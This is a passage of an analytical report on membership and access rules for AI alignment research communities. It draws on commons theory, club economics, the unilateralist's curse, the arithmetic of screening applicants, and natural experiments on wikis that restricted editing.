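# How open should alignment research communities be? Membership and access rules

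## What membership and access rules decide, and for whom

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that aims to "make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values," a standard definition quoted by Ball and Hackemann (2026) in *Position*. The work runs from mathematics about idealised agents to everyday engineering, such as filtering the text a model learns from, training the model on human ratings of its answers, and screening its output after public release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives the purpose as keeping advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial to society" on the page for its funding programme, *The Alignment Project*.

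Alignment researchers gather in several kinds of community. Online forums such as the AI Alignment Forum let them post and criticise ideas without waiting for a publisher. Journals select finished work after expert review, and one of them, the Alignment Journal, began inviting papers in 2026. Training programmes such as the PIBBSS Fellowship prepare people for the field over a fixed term. Nonprofits such as Resolution employ their own researchers and choose their own agendas. Company consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum bring competing AI developers together to work on safety.

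All of these bodies need two rules. The membership boundary decides who belongs and what rights members have. The access boundary decides who may see or use a resource, whether or not they are members. The two groups can differ greatly in size. Anyone can read the AI Alignment Forum, which had somewhere between 50 and 100 full members in 2021.

### Five rights that "open" and "closed" run together

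Scholars of fisheries and forests faced a similar confusion decades ago. Schlager and Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, complained that their colleagues used "common-property resource" for property owned by a government, property owned by nobody, and property owned and defended by a community of users. They proposed to split ownership into separate rights: to enter, to take away the product, to manage how people use the resource, to decide who may enter, and to sell or lease those last two rights. Fishing communities can hold some of these rights without others. Salmon fishers in Alaska could sell their permits, but a state commission decided how many permits existed. The net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, made their own rules about where each crew could set its net but had no say over who came to fish. Schlager and Ostrom put most weight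 on the difference between exercising a right and helping to decide what rights people will have in future.

Hess and Ostrom (2005), in *A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons*, adapted the scheme to digital collections such as university repositories. They added the right to contribute material and the right to remove one's own material, bringing the total to seven rights.

Membership and access rules in an alignment community mainly decide who holds five rights. Reading means seeing the results, and sometimes the drafts and arguments behind them. Contributing means adding one's own work to the pool. Using shared models or data means running, inspecting or altering the material the results depend on. Judging means helping to decide which work the community accepts or promotes. Governing means setting the rules, including who holds the other four rights. Hess and Ostrom's list has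 no separate entry for judging, which would probably fall under management. Judging is separate here because a reviewer can get a paper rejected without having any say in how the journal runs.

The rules of two existing bodies show how the rights come apart.

| Right | AI Alignment Forum | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Anyone | Anyone; authors must also post a public preprint |
| Contributing | Members post directly; everyone else goes through review | By invitation at first, with submissions from all planned for October 2026 |
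| Using shared models or data | Hardly arises, since the site holds discussion | Editors encourage authors to deposit code and data in public repositories |
| Judging | Members and administrators choose which outside work to promote | Anyone may volunteer to review a paper; editors choose among them |
| Governing | The team behind LessWrong, a related public forum, runs the site; a board with members from major research organisations oversees large decisions | Eight senior editors decide scholarly questions and approve or remove senior editors; two managing editors run operations |

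Anyone can read the journal and the forum, and a few people govern each. A stranger with the right expertise can offer to review for the journal, but only people who are already trusted on the forum can promote other people's work there.

The third right matters most at the companies that build the largest models. When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant for outside alignment researchers in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it conceded that independent researchers often find it difficult to do work that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing power. They may read every paper a company publishes and still be unable to repeat the experiments. Use also comes in degrees, and Ball and Hackemann's comparison of alignment methods gives a rough scale. Changing what a model learned from its original training text requires control of the whole training process. Retraining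 a finished model requires a copy of its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and adding instructions or filters requires only the ability to run it. A community that shares a model therefore has to specify which of these levels of access it is granting.

### A commons has rules

*The Knowledge Commons Framework* (Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison, 2017), a chapter of the book *Governing Medical Knowledge Commons*, defines a commons by the institutionalised sharing of resources among the members of a community. This report uses "knowledge commons" to mean a pool of knowledge that a community shares and governs under its own rules. According to the chapter, such pools are usually quite open, but most set some limit on who contributes, what goes into the pool, who may use it or how. This differs from the popular idea of a commons as a resource that anyone may use freely.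 Elsewhere in the book, Strandburg and Frischmann expressly separate knowledge commons from a commitment to "unregulated openness." *Knowledge Commons* (Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg, 2017) names self-governance as a key feature, meaning that the people who share the resource make at least some of the rules themselves.

A commons is managed by a community, unlike a resource open to all without rules. Schlager and Ostrom describe a lagoon in Turkey that the government leased to a fishing cooperative. To join, a fisher had to have lived in one of three nearby villages for at least six months and have no income from wages. Members patrolled the edge of their waters and caught three outside boats in 1983. The lagoon was a commons because its members enforced limits on who could fish there. Without the patrols and the residence rule, it would have been open to anyone.

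Access rules for knowledge serve a different purpose from rules for fishing, because reading a proof leaves just as much of it for the next person. A community therefore doesn't need to limit readers to conserve the proof. Hess and Ostrom argue that outsiders who search and download from a repository improve it by using it, and that the real waste is a repository nobody uses. But the time and money needed to produce and check the work are limited. A thousand weak submissions can overwhelm a forum that can handle a million readers. This is the best general reason for opening reading more widely than contributing.

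Knowledge also has boundaries that are "built rather than found," as Strandburg and colleagues put it, out of secrecy, law and custom. They add that a person may be unable to forget knowledge after exposure to it. A community can therefore correct a mistake about membership more easily than a mistake about access. It can expel a member later, but it cannot make readers forget what it has published, so a decision to publish is for practical purposes final.

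### Three concerns and how they pull apart

Arguments for closing a community most often start from dual-use research, meaning research whose results can be used both to protect and to harm. Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment research is a clear case, even though its aim is safety. The same training methods that teach a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can teach it to refuse questions about a massacre. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

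The risk of misuse doesn't imply that alignment researchers should stop publishing. Ball and Hackemann worry most about misuse by governments and large AI developers, and a rule against unknown newcomers does little about a developer whose staff are already members. They propose competition among models, better audits, public education and more reflection by researchers. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the size of the danger as an open empirical question and recommends that technical papers include a short assessment of how irresponsible people might use the method. There is no agreed standard for such an assessment. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) reports that even biology, where the problem is much older, has no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits, and that journals screen manuscripts unevenly.

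*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the related term information hazard for a risk that arises from spreading true information. Some of its distinctions bear on access rules. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and a community can restrict access to those. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can spread despite any access restrictions because a single sentence is enough to convey it. An attention hazard arises when discussion points an adversary toward the most promising material among much that is already in print. Secrecy may make this hazard worse, because a clumsy attempt to suppress a topic signals that it is valuable. The paper catalogues these harms without estimating how common they are or comparing them with the benefits of publishing, so a community can use it to identify hazards but not to decide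 how much to restrict access.

The second concern is quality control, which means telling sound work from unsound and getting the sound work to the people who need it. The argument for selective membership here is that attention is scarce. In its plan of features and policies, the Alignment Journal says that online forums rarely give deep expert review to any but the most popular posts, while machine-learning conferences rely on a reviewing pool that is "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated." The journal intends to pay reviewers, most likely $500 to $2,000 a paper, which suggests how much careful reading costs. Bostrom gives another reason to be selective. Topics that attract cranks can drive away able researchers who fear for their reputations, so a forum that admits everyone may lose the people it most wants.

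Quality control is also a reason to open up. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) lists the near-absence of institutionalised independent verification among the field's main gaps, and independent verification requires that outsiders have access to the work. The paper proposes a code that includes a four-level ladder of disclosure, meant to reconcile transparency with information hazards and commercial secrecy. This is a form of tiered access, in which different groups may see or use different parts of a resource under different conditions.

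The third concern is capture, in which a funder, company or faction steers a body away from the body's stated purpose to serve its own interests. Alignment research is exposed to capture because the companies whose products need scrutiny also have the money, the models and many of the experts. OpenAI's grant, for example, went to The Alignment Project, the AISI fund. In the UK government's announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a supporter says the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches." The grant may well pay for such teams. Capture depends on whether the funder gains influence over who judges the work and who governs the body, so a grant alone doesn't prove it. The Alignment Journal has an adviser who works at OpenAI and a senior editor who leads a team at Google DeepMind. It also provides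 for an ombudsman from its advisory board, so that someone without a conflict of interest can hear complaints against editors.

A rule that helps with one of these concerns can hurt another. Keeping a group small, for example, makes leaks less likely but makes the group easier to capture. Suppose each person who knows a dangerous result has a 1 percent chance of accidentally revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent, in a group of 10, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, in a group of 100. Now suppose the same people set the group's policy by majority vote and a company wants to control that policy. It would have to win over 6 people in the smaller group and 51 in the larger one.

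Leaks and influence are messier in practice. Even a large group is vulnerable if anyone may join and every member votes, because a company can enrol its employees. Separating the five rights removes part of the conflict, since ten people can hold the dangerous result while a hundred elect and dismiss them. But the hundred then have to judge the ten's performance without seeing what they are guarding, so secrecy also makes quality control harder.

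### Two ways for an entry rule to fail

Any rule about who gets in will sometimes admit people who do harm or poor work and sometimes reject people who would have helped. With the same information about applicants, a stricter rule leads to fewer wrongful admissions but more wrongful rejections.

Communities notice when they have admitted a bad member much more easily than when they have turned away a good researcher. A bad member leaves evidence, such as careless posts, a leaked document or a quarrel that everyone remembers. When a community rejects a good researcher, the work they would have done there never happens, or happens elsewhere under another name. Suppose a hundred people apply to a forum, twenty of whom would do valuable work, and the administrators admit ten, including eight of those twenty. Anyone who later reads the membership list can find the two mistaken admissions, but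 not the twelve people who were wrongly rejected.

Ordinary procedure makes exclusions harder to see. An administrator explained in the comments on the LessWrong post *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* that the team does not reply to membership applications and only considers them when it next sends out invitations. The Alignment Journal plans to publish a reviewer's assessment of each paper it accepts, but nothing similar for the papers it declines, and admits that reviewers could still "torpedo good papers unjustly without being revealed." The Alignment Forum's treatment of individual posts is partly an exception. According to its *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, a rejected post stays public on LessWrong and its author receives at least a one-sentence explanation, so a sceptic could check years later whether the forum had refused anything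 important. That check would still miss people who never wrote a post because they expected a refusal.

Administrators who learn only from visible failures will tend to tighten membership and access rules after each one, and they will not be able to tell from their records when the rules have become too strict.

The evidence on where to draw these boundaries comes from formal models, experiments, case studies of other fields, the record of alignment communities, and data on who publishes and who pays. None of these settles the question alone. Models depend on their assumptions, and experiments mostly test tasks unlike alignment research. Case studies cannot show what would have happened under a different rule, and community records and publication counts leave out the people who never got in.

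## What formal models say about letting more people in

A well-tested argument for a firm membership boundary comes from research on shared fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. In the late 1980s the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had managed such resources for generations with others whose arrangements had collapsed. She found no specific rules that the successful communities had in common, but she identified eight more general patterns, which she called design principles. She reviewed them almost twenty years later in a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009). The first principle is that a lasting community clearly defines both the resource and the people who have rights to it.

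Ostrom's reasons have to do with trust. Many people will limit their own harvest and help with upkeep as long as they believe others are doing the same. If strangers can arrive and take what they like, anyone who holds back is "a sucker," in her word. A group that decides its own membership can exclude people who refuse its rules, so the remaining members know whom they can rely on. Standard game theory predicts no cooperation when people choose once and independently, and nobody enforces promises. In experiments of this kind, people still contribute 40 to 60 percent of the ideal amount on average. A boundary protects this willingness to cooperate from people who would exploit it.

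The principles have held up fairly well. Ostrom reports that her student Michael Cox coded 33 papers that tested them against particular forests, pastures, fisheries and canals. Twenty-four were moderately or highly supportive, and only one was strongly negative. Critics of the boundary principle mostly wanted to refine it. A boundary on a map achieves little by itself. In one farming community beside Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve, almost 80 percent of farmers knew nothing about the reserve or its limits. Two critics proposed adding that users must be able to defend the resource against outsiders. Others pointed to African herders, whose territories overlap. Each group has priority on its home pasture, but neighbours may graze there in a dry year.

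Knowledge fits the principle less well, because reading a result doesn't use it up. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, list knowledge, like the ozone layer, as a commons without clear boundaries. They warn that problems with natural resources, such as overharvesting, may not apply to knowledge. Ostrom's colleagues later extended her method of analysis into a separate Governing Knowledge Commons framework. Sustaining the Knowledge Commons' *Open access versus the commons* adds that nobody knows how far her principles apply where re-use has no limit. The critics' point about defence is especially awkward here, because a group can't control access to a file once someone outside it has a copy.

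Ostrom's argument supports a clear membership boundary wherever members depend on one another's effort, as they do when they review each other's papers, but it gives no reason to limit who can read those papers.

### Crowding and the theory of clubs

In 1965 the economist James Buchanan asked how large a group should be when its members share something that can become crowded, such as a swimming pool. His theory of clubs assumes that all members are alike and that keeping people out costs nothing. Each newcomer pays part of the fixed cost, which lowers everyone else's bill, but also makes the pool more crowded. If s members split a cost C equally, each pays C/s, and one more member lowers each bill by about C/s². The club should keep admitting people until this saving equals the harm each member suffers from the extra crowding. Multiplying both sides by s gives a simpler rule, which is to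 stop when the newcomer's own contribution, C/s, equals the total harm from crowding that they impose on the group.

The scarce resource in a research community is reviewers' time, and members contribute mainly work. Suppose every paper needs three reviews of five hours each. A member who submits two papers a year uses 30 hours of reviewing. If they also write six reviews, they replace the hours they use, so a community of such members could keep growing. If they write only one, they add 25 hours a year to the queue, and 40 such members add 1,000 hours. The sustainable size therefore depends on how much members review for each paper they submit. Similarly, Ostrom's second design principle is that what people take should be in proportion to what they contribute.

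Later economists allowed members to use the club at different rates and replaced the flat fee with a toll for each visit. A journal or forum could do the same by requiring members to write a certain number of reviews for each submission they make. It would then have less need to predict which applicants will become a burden.

AI is likely to make this kind of crowding worse. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out parts of the research process on their own, in some cases through to a finished manuscript. Developers had released code for 83 percent of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38 percent. A person with such a system can submit far more than they can review, and missing records make each submission slower to check.

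The weakest assumption in Buchanan's theory, when applied to research, is that members are alike. Five hours from an expert may expose an error that fifty hours from a beginner would miss, and an editor also has to read the beginner's review, so the choice of members can matter more than their number. Another problem is that a club in the theory maximises the benefit to its own members. Alignment research is supposed to help people outside the community, so members who consider only their own waiting time will stop admitting people too soon.

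### The unilateralist's curse

Crowding builds up gradually, but one person can release a dangerous result in an afternoon. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any one member can act for everyone. Such groups tend to act too often because the most optimistic member decides, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse. In one of its examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, intending to do good but misjudging the consequences.

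In the model, an action has a true value that nobody knows. Each of n people estimates it with an independent error and acts if the estimate is positive. When the true value is negative, each person has probability p of wrongly estimating it as positive. The chance that nobody makes this mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The probability p depends on how harmful the action is compared with the usual size of people's errors. If the harm equals one standard deviation of the errors, p is 16 percent, and a group of four has about an even chance of making the mistake. A harm about twice as large lowers p to 2 percent. The table shows what happens to a release that harmful under different arrangements.

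| Arrangement | 10 people | 50 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges independently and anyone may release | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| People judge in like-minded blocs of ten, and anyone may release | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| Release needs any two members who independently favour it | 2% | 26% | 91% |
| Release also needs the consent of one assigned outside referee, who errs 2% of the time | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2% |

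Correlated judgement lowers the risk because a like-minded group has only one chance to make the mistake, whatever its size. But it also makes a majority vote less reliable. If 50 people judge independently, the chance that a majority will favour the harmful release is negligible. If all 50 share a single judgement, the majority will be wrong 2 percent of the time, as often as one person would. A community that admits only people who think alike is therefore less likely to contain a lone leaker, but also less likely to contain anyone who notices a shared error.

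Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone hold back enough to cancel the bias toward acting. They can pool evidence and reasoning, though this doesn't work when the evidence is dangerous to share. They can also require a higher estimated value before acting. In a worked example with typical errors of size 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. Or they can keep their own opinions but defer to the group on whether to act, for instance by holding a majority vote or imagining its result. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though few groups would accept that rule.

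The last two rows of the table show that an assigned referee works much better than a seconder chosen by the releaser, because in a large group an optimist can keep asking potential seconders until someone agrees. This holds provided the releaser can't choose the referee and the referee doesn't share the releaser's assumptions.

Giving every member a veto creates the reverse problem. Suppose each of 50 people has a 2 percent chance of misjudging a useful paper as harmful, and any of them can block it. The same formula gives a 64 percent chance that the group will wrongly suppress the paper. Bostrom and colleagues count such cases as part of the curse and cite the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as an example. Requiring unanimity for every publication is therefore a poor safeguard.

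Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to their own principle. They concede that it might have done harm if people had followed it throughout history, since mavericks who defied their contemporaries were behind much of what people now regard as progress. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against him. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars were perhaps so deferential that some excess boldness did good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasizes their concession about history. Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the curse doesn't afflict agents as such, because rational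 ones who know they are fallible act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues agree about ideal reasoners but doubt that people can do the necessary calculation, which usually requires estimating how many others could act.

The formula has two further limits. First, it uses the same p for everyone. If 49 members each have a 0.1 percent chance of releasing a harmful result and one has a 50 percent chance, the group's risk is about 52 percent, almost all of it due to one person. Identifying that person would be much more useful than keeping the group small. Second, n includes everyone who could release the result, even outsiders who could work it out themselves. If there are already 50 such outsiders, giving ten more people access raises the risk only from 64 to 70 percent.

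### Screening for malice and screening for quality

The curse concerns honest mistakes, but communities also want to keep out people who intend harm. How well any screen works depends heavily on the base rate, the share of applicants who are a problem.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and two are malicious. A screen catches 90 percent of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 10 percent of honest ones. On average, it stops 1.8 malicious people and turns away 99.8 honest ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the people it rejects are malicious. Now suppose 700 of the 1,000 applicants would do poor work, and an equally accurate screen is used to find them. It turns away 630 of them and only 30 good researchers. The share of good researchers rises from 30 percent of applicants to 79 percent of those admitted.

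| Screen | Problem applicants stopped | Good applicants rejected | Good applicants rejected per problem applicant stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice: 2 in 1,000 | 1.8 | 99.8 | 55 |
| Malice: 2 in 1,000, with an independent second check before rejection | 1.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Malice: 2 among 50 people who seek sensitive material | 1.8 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Quality: 700 in 1,000 | 630 | 30 | 0.05 |
| Quality: 700 in 1,000, with a screen that is right only 70% of the time | 490 | 90 | 0.18 |

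The last column also shows how much harm a bad member must do, relative to the good a good member does, for each screen to be worthwhile. Screening everyone for malice is worthwhile only if one malicious member would do more harm than 55 honest members would do good. That is hard to believe of a discussion forum whose moderators can delete posts and close accounts, but more plausible where a member could copy a powerful model's weights or the details of an attack that has no defence. A quality screen is worthwhile if a poor member does more than a twentieth as much harm as a good member does good. Even for the much cruder screen in the last row, the threshold is less than a fifth.

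The two middle rows suggest two ways a community can look for rare malicious people without excluding so many others. It can have a second person independently review each rejection, or leave general membership open and screen only the few people who ask for sensitive material. The second method, a form of tiered access, works best when malicious people apply for the sensitive material and most honest people don't need it.

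These figures are illustrative, and the arithmetic leaves out problems that real screens have. Malicious applicants can study the criteria and prepare a respectable record, so the 90 percent catch rate may fall while the number of honest people rejected stays the same. A second check helps less if both checkers distrust the same unfamiliar institutions. Quality screens may make mistakes especially on unusual applicants, and the 30 good researchers they reject could be worth more than 30 typical ones. A community can also discover a poor researcher after admission and stop promoting their work, which makes the error fairly easy to correct. Trial membership therefore suits quality control, but it offers little protection against someone who needs to see a secret only once.

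### When publication helps defenders

Both the curse and the screening calculation assume a release that would do harm. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when that is true. Publishing research that people could misuse may help attackers, but it may also help others protect themselves. Their framework, which has no equations, centers on how much each side would gain from publication that it would not have obtained anyway.

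Publication helps attackers most when they can apply a result but couldn't have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". It gives little to attackers who could make the discovery on their own or who lack the skill to use it. Which attackers fall in the zone depends on what is published. A new scientific insight helps highly capable attackers, ready-made code helps less skilled ones, and trained model weights help those who can't afford the training. A community that publishes a paper but holds back its code therefore mainly hinders less skilled attackers.

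Defenders may also have known about the problem already. If they didn't, publication helps them only if the problem can be solved, someone will work on it, and the solution can reach everyone at a reasonable cost.

Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A company can often write a patch within weeks and send it automatically to every user. New flaws are also common and fairly easy to find, so attackers may well discover them on their own. Security researchers therefore tend to warn the company first and publish later. This amounts to an embargo, a fixed period during which only a named group may know about the flaw.

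In 2003 a computer security researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called this irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems around the world by hand. Knowledge of uranium enrichment is a more extreme case, since a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a shelter.

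Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI resemble the lock more than the software flaw, because they exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Automatic detection may help, but the team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that the fakes which got past their detector were harder to detect afterwards. Detecting false voices might also require someone to monitor private calls. Large technology companies would have to provide many of the defences, but publication adds less to what they know because they employ enough researchers to make some of the discoveries themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more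 often than it does in computer security.

The opposing argument is that serious attackers will build the tools anyway, so secrecy only handicaps defenders. Grover's makers published it for this reason. When OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this argument accounts for only the most capable attackers, not those with less talent and computing power. Reproducing a model from a published paper is also much easier than having the original idea.

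They are less convincing when they tell researchers to disregard the possibility that another group will soon publish the same thing. They argue that a researcher should ask what decision would be best if the whole field adopted it. That is the right question for a body that can set rules for the field, but a single forum can't do that. If a rival is about to publish, a forum that withholds the result loses the chance to discuss it and delays its release by only a few weeks.

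The framework covers only security, leaving out scientific progress and the public's ability to see what AI laboratories are doing. Shevlane and Dafoe consider both important enough to outweigh some added misuse. The framework's main examples also come from the text generators of 2019. It would probably give different answers for different alignment results. If someone finds a way around one model's safeguards, the developer can often fix it, so it makes sense to publish after a short embargo. A better general method for training models to refuse requests could aid the censorship that Ball and Hackemann describe, and the people whose questions are refused would be unable to fix the model themselves.

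### How much members should hear from one another

A community that admits more people must also decide how closely to connect them. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) found that a group of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results.

His model is like a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1 percent of the time, but they know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 percent. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug the doctor currently favours. The doctors then update their beliefs about the new drug using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Each doctor's evidence is their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. A doctor who returns to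 the old drug produces no more evidence about the new one, so if everyone returns to it, research on the better drug stops permanently.

Zollman compared groups in which every doctor sees all the results with groups arranged in a ring, where each sees only those of two neighbours. Fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more often wrong. An unlucky run of results reaches every doctor at once and can lead them all to drop the new drug. In a ring, the same results reach only a few doctors, while the others keep testing the drug and eventually persuade their neighbours to return to it.

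*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017) reports rerunning the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings and finding the benefit in only a small range of them. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51 percent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 percent. Larger groups and larger batches of patients also reduced it. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right 100 percent of the time and the fully connected group 99.12 percent, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

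In his survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that the benefit depends on how difficult the problem is. He also cites several experiments in which people searched for good solutions to a puzzle and limiting what they saw of each other's work sometimes improved the group's result.

Some alignment questions may well fall in the difficult range, because the field is small, decisive evidence is scarce, and two approaches can look about equally promising for years. But Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which real communities resemble which model. They also think there are better remedies than withholding good data, such as researchers being more stubborn or more willing to explore unpopular options, or the community demanding more evidence before it abandons a theory. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective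 Problem Solving* likewise treats sparse communication as one of many ways to keep a group working on several approaches until it has explored them properly.

In the simulations, larger groups were more accurate because they collected more evidence, so these findings are not a reason to admit fewer people. A community that wants to protect diversity can admit many people and let several teams work somewhat separately before they compare results.

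Separation is a disadvantage when someone is trying to capture the community. Rosenstock and colleagues point to a variant of the model in which biased agents try only to win others over to their view. In that variant, well-connected groups do better, plausibly because honest results from elsewhere offset the biased ones. A small, isolated programme that gets most of its information from a single company would lack that protection.

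Connections can also be too unequal. Zollman reports that in models where people share opinions instead of data, groups are usually most accurate when everyone has the same number of links, unless the best-connected people are also the most reliable. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) discusses a model in which people also feel pressure to agree. When everyone was linked to one central figure, their stated opinions revealed very little about what they thought. Even an open forum could have this problem if its members all follow the same few prominent writers.

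The order in which people speak also matters. Zollman's survey describes a game in which players guess whether a bag holds more red or more blue marbles. Each player privately draws three marbles, and the players then announce their guesses in turn. Suppose the first three say red and the fourth has drawn two blue and one red. The fourth should still say red, because the first player must have drawn at least two reds, and the second player's answer is slight further evidence for red. Later players reason the same way, so the group can settle on the wrong colour even when the combined draws point to the right one. A majority vote on a risky publication, or a panel of reviewers, can fail in the same way, so members should record their own judgements before they see anyone else's.

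## Experiments and natural experiments on opening and closing communities

A model can show what an entry rule would do under certain assumptions. Researchers can learn what a rule does in practice by studying a community that changed its rule while something comparable stayed the same. Communities seldom change their rules at random, so most of the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an event such as a legal agreement or a scientist's change of job alters access to some things but not others. The best examples come from wikis and biology. They cover contributing and the use of shared materials much better than they cover judging or governing.

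### What wikis lost when they required accounts

Wikipedia lets people edit without an account, although by some estimates unregistered editors commit as much as 97 percent of its vandalism. Its members have often proposed requiring accounts. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) measured what happened on 136 other wikis that adopted this rule. They were on Wikia (now Fandom), a hosting company whose wikis often covered games, television and other popular culture. People could register under any pseudonym, so the rule was about as light a membership boundary as a community can have.

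Hill and Shaw compared each wiki with itself over the eight weeks before and after the change, allowing for its existing trend. They counted an edit as low quality if another user later undid it completely. They also scored each edit by how many words it added and how long those words survived later revisions. The table gives their estimates for a typical wiki.

| Weekly measure | Before | After | Change | 95% range |
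|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that someone later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% | −69% to −83% |
| Edits that stood | 617 | 409 | −34% | −21% to −45% |
| Words added, weighted by survival | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% | −30% to −56% |
| Accounts contributing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% | +9% to +37% |

The rule deterred 242 edits a week, of which only 34 were bad, so the wiki lost about six good edits for every bad one it avoided. An administrator could easily have taken the rule for a success, because the share of bad edits fell from about 7 percent to 2 percent. The rise in new accounts might have partly made up for the lost edits, but it was no longer statistically significant once Hill and Shaw left out the largest wikis.

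The rule didn't directly affect people who already had accounts, but they also contributed less, and their lasting edits fell by about 37 percent. If barriers only discouraged the people who faced them, established members should have produced more, because they had less vandalism to clean up. Hill and Shaw suggest that even poor contributions from strangers prompt regular members to work on a page, since someone who comes to fix a clumsy sentence may go on to rewrite the section.

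The study's main weakness is that administrators chose when to impose the rule, and there was no comparison group of wikis that kept the old one. If administrators acted during a burst of vandalism, bad edits would have declined anyway, along with the work of repairing them. Hill and Shaw found no sign of this but could not rule it out, and they don't claim that their results apply to wikis that never required accounts. Results also varied, with lasting edits falling on 86 wikis and rising on 50. Still, the losses resemble those elsewhere. Hill and Shaw cite an estimate that a citizen-science project received over 60 percent more classifications when it didn't require accounts, and an unpublished Wikimedia Foundation study in which asking people to register reduced productivity by 25 to 30 percent.

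The six-to-one ratio depends on bad edits being rare. If the rule always deterred 77 percent of bad edits and 34 percent of good ones, it would stop equal numbers of each when 31 percent of all edits were bad, and more bad edits than good ones above that share. Machine-written submissions could push a community past this point, and some open-source software projects already limit machine-written code. But software can also register an account, so the rule might deter a much smaller share of bad machine-written submissions.

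The time it takes to deal with a bad contribution matters too. Wiki users can undo vandalism in seconds, and bots do much of this work on large projects, but an expert may need hours to find the error in a plausible alignment argument. A research forum could therefore reasonably accept losing more good contributions than a wiki should to avoid a bad one, though it would need to know roughly how many it was losing.

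Communities can also let everyone submit but hold newcomers' work until a trusted member approves it. Tran et al. (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 language editions of Wikipedia that introduced such a system. They found little evidence of a major effect on the quality of contributions. Edits by unregistered users appeared to fall when the system started, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. With so few editions, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It gives no strong reason to expect prior review to improve what people submit, though review may still keep some bad material from readers.

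### How Wikipedia lost newcomers

A community can become more closed without changing its formal membership rules. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) investigated whether the quality controls editors had introduced during the site's rapid growth were driving newcomers away.

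To check whether newcomers had simply become worse, Halfaker and colleagues sampled 100 from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, and volunteers rated their first edits without seeing the dates. The share who were at least trying to help fell from 92 percent in early 2005 to 80 percent in early 2006, then stayed roughly level. But the reception of these well-meaning newcomers continued to worsen. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 percent, and the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 percent.

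Reviewing had also become less personal. One tool, Huggle, showed editors a queue of suspicious changes that they could approve or undo with a single click. Wikipedia's custom was that a person who disagreed with a decision could raise it on the article's discussion page, and the editor who made it should reply. In 2010, editors who worked by hand replied to newcomers 56 percent of the time, compared with an average of 7 percent for Huggle users.

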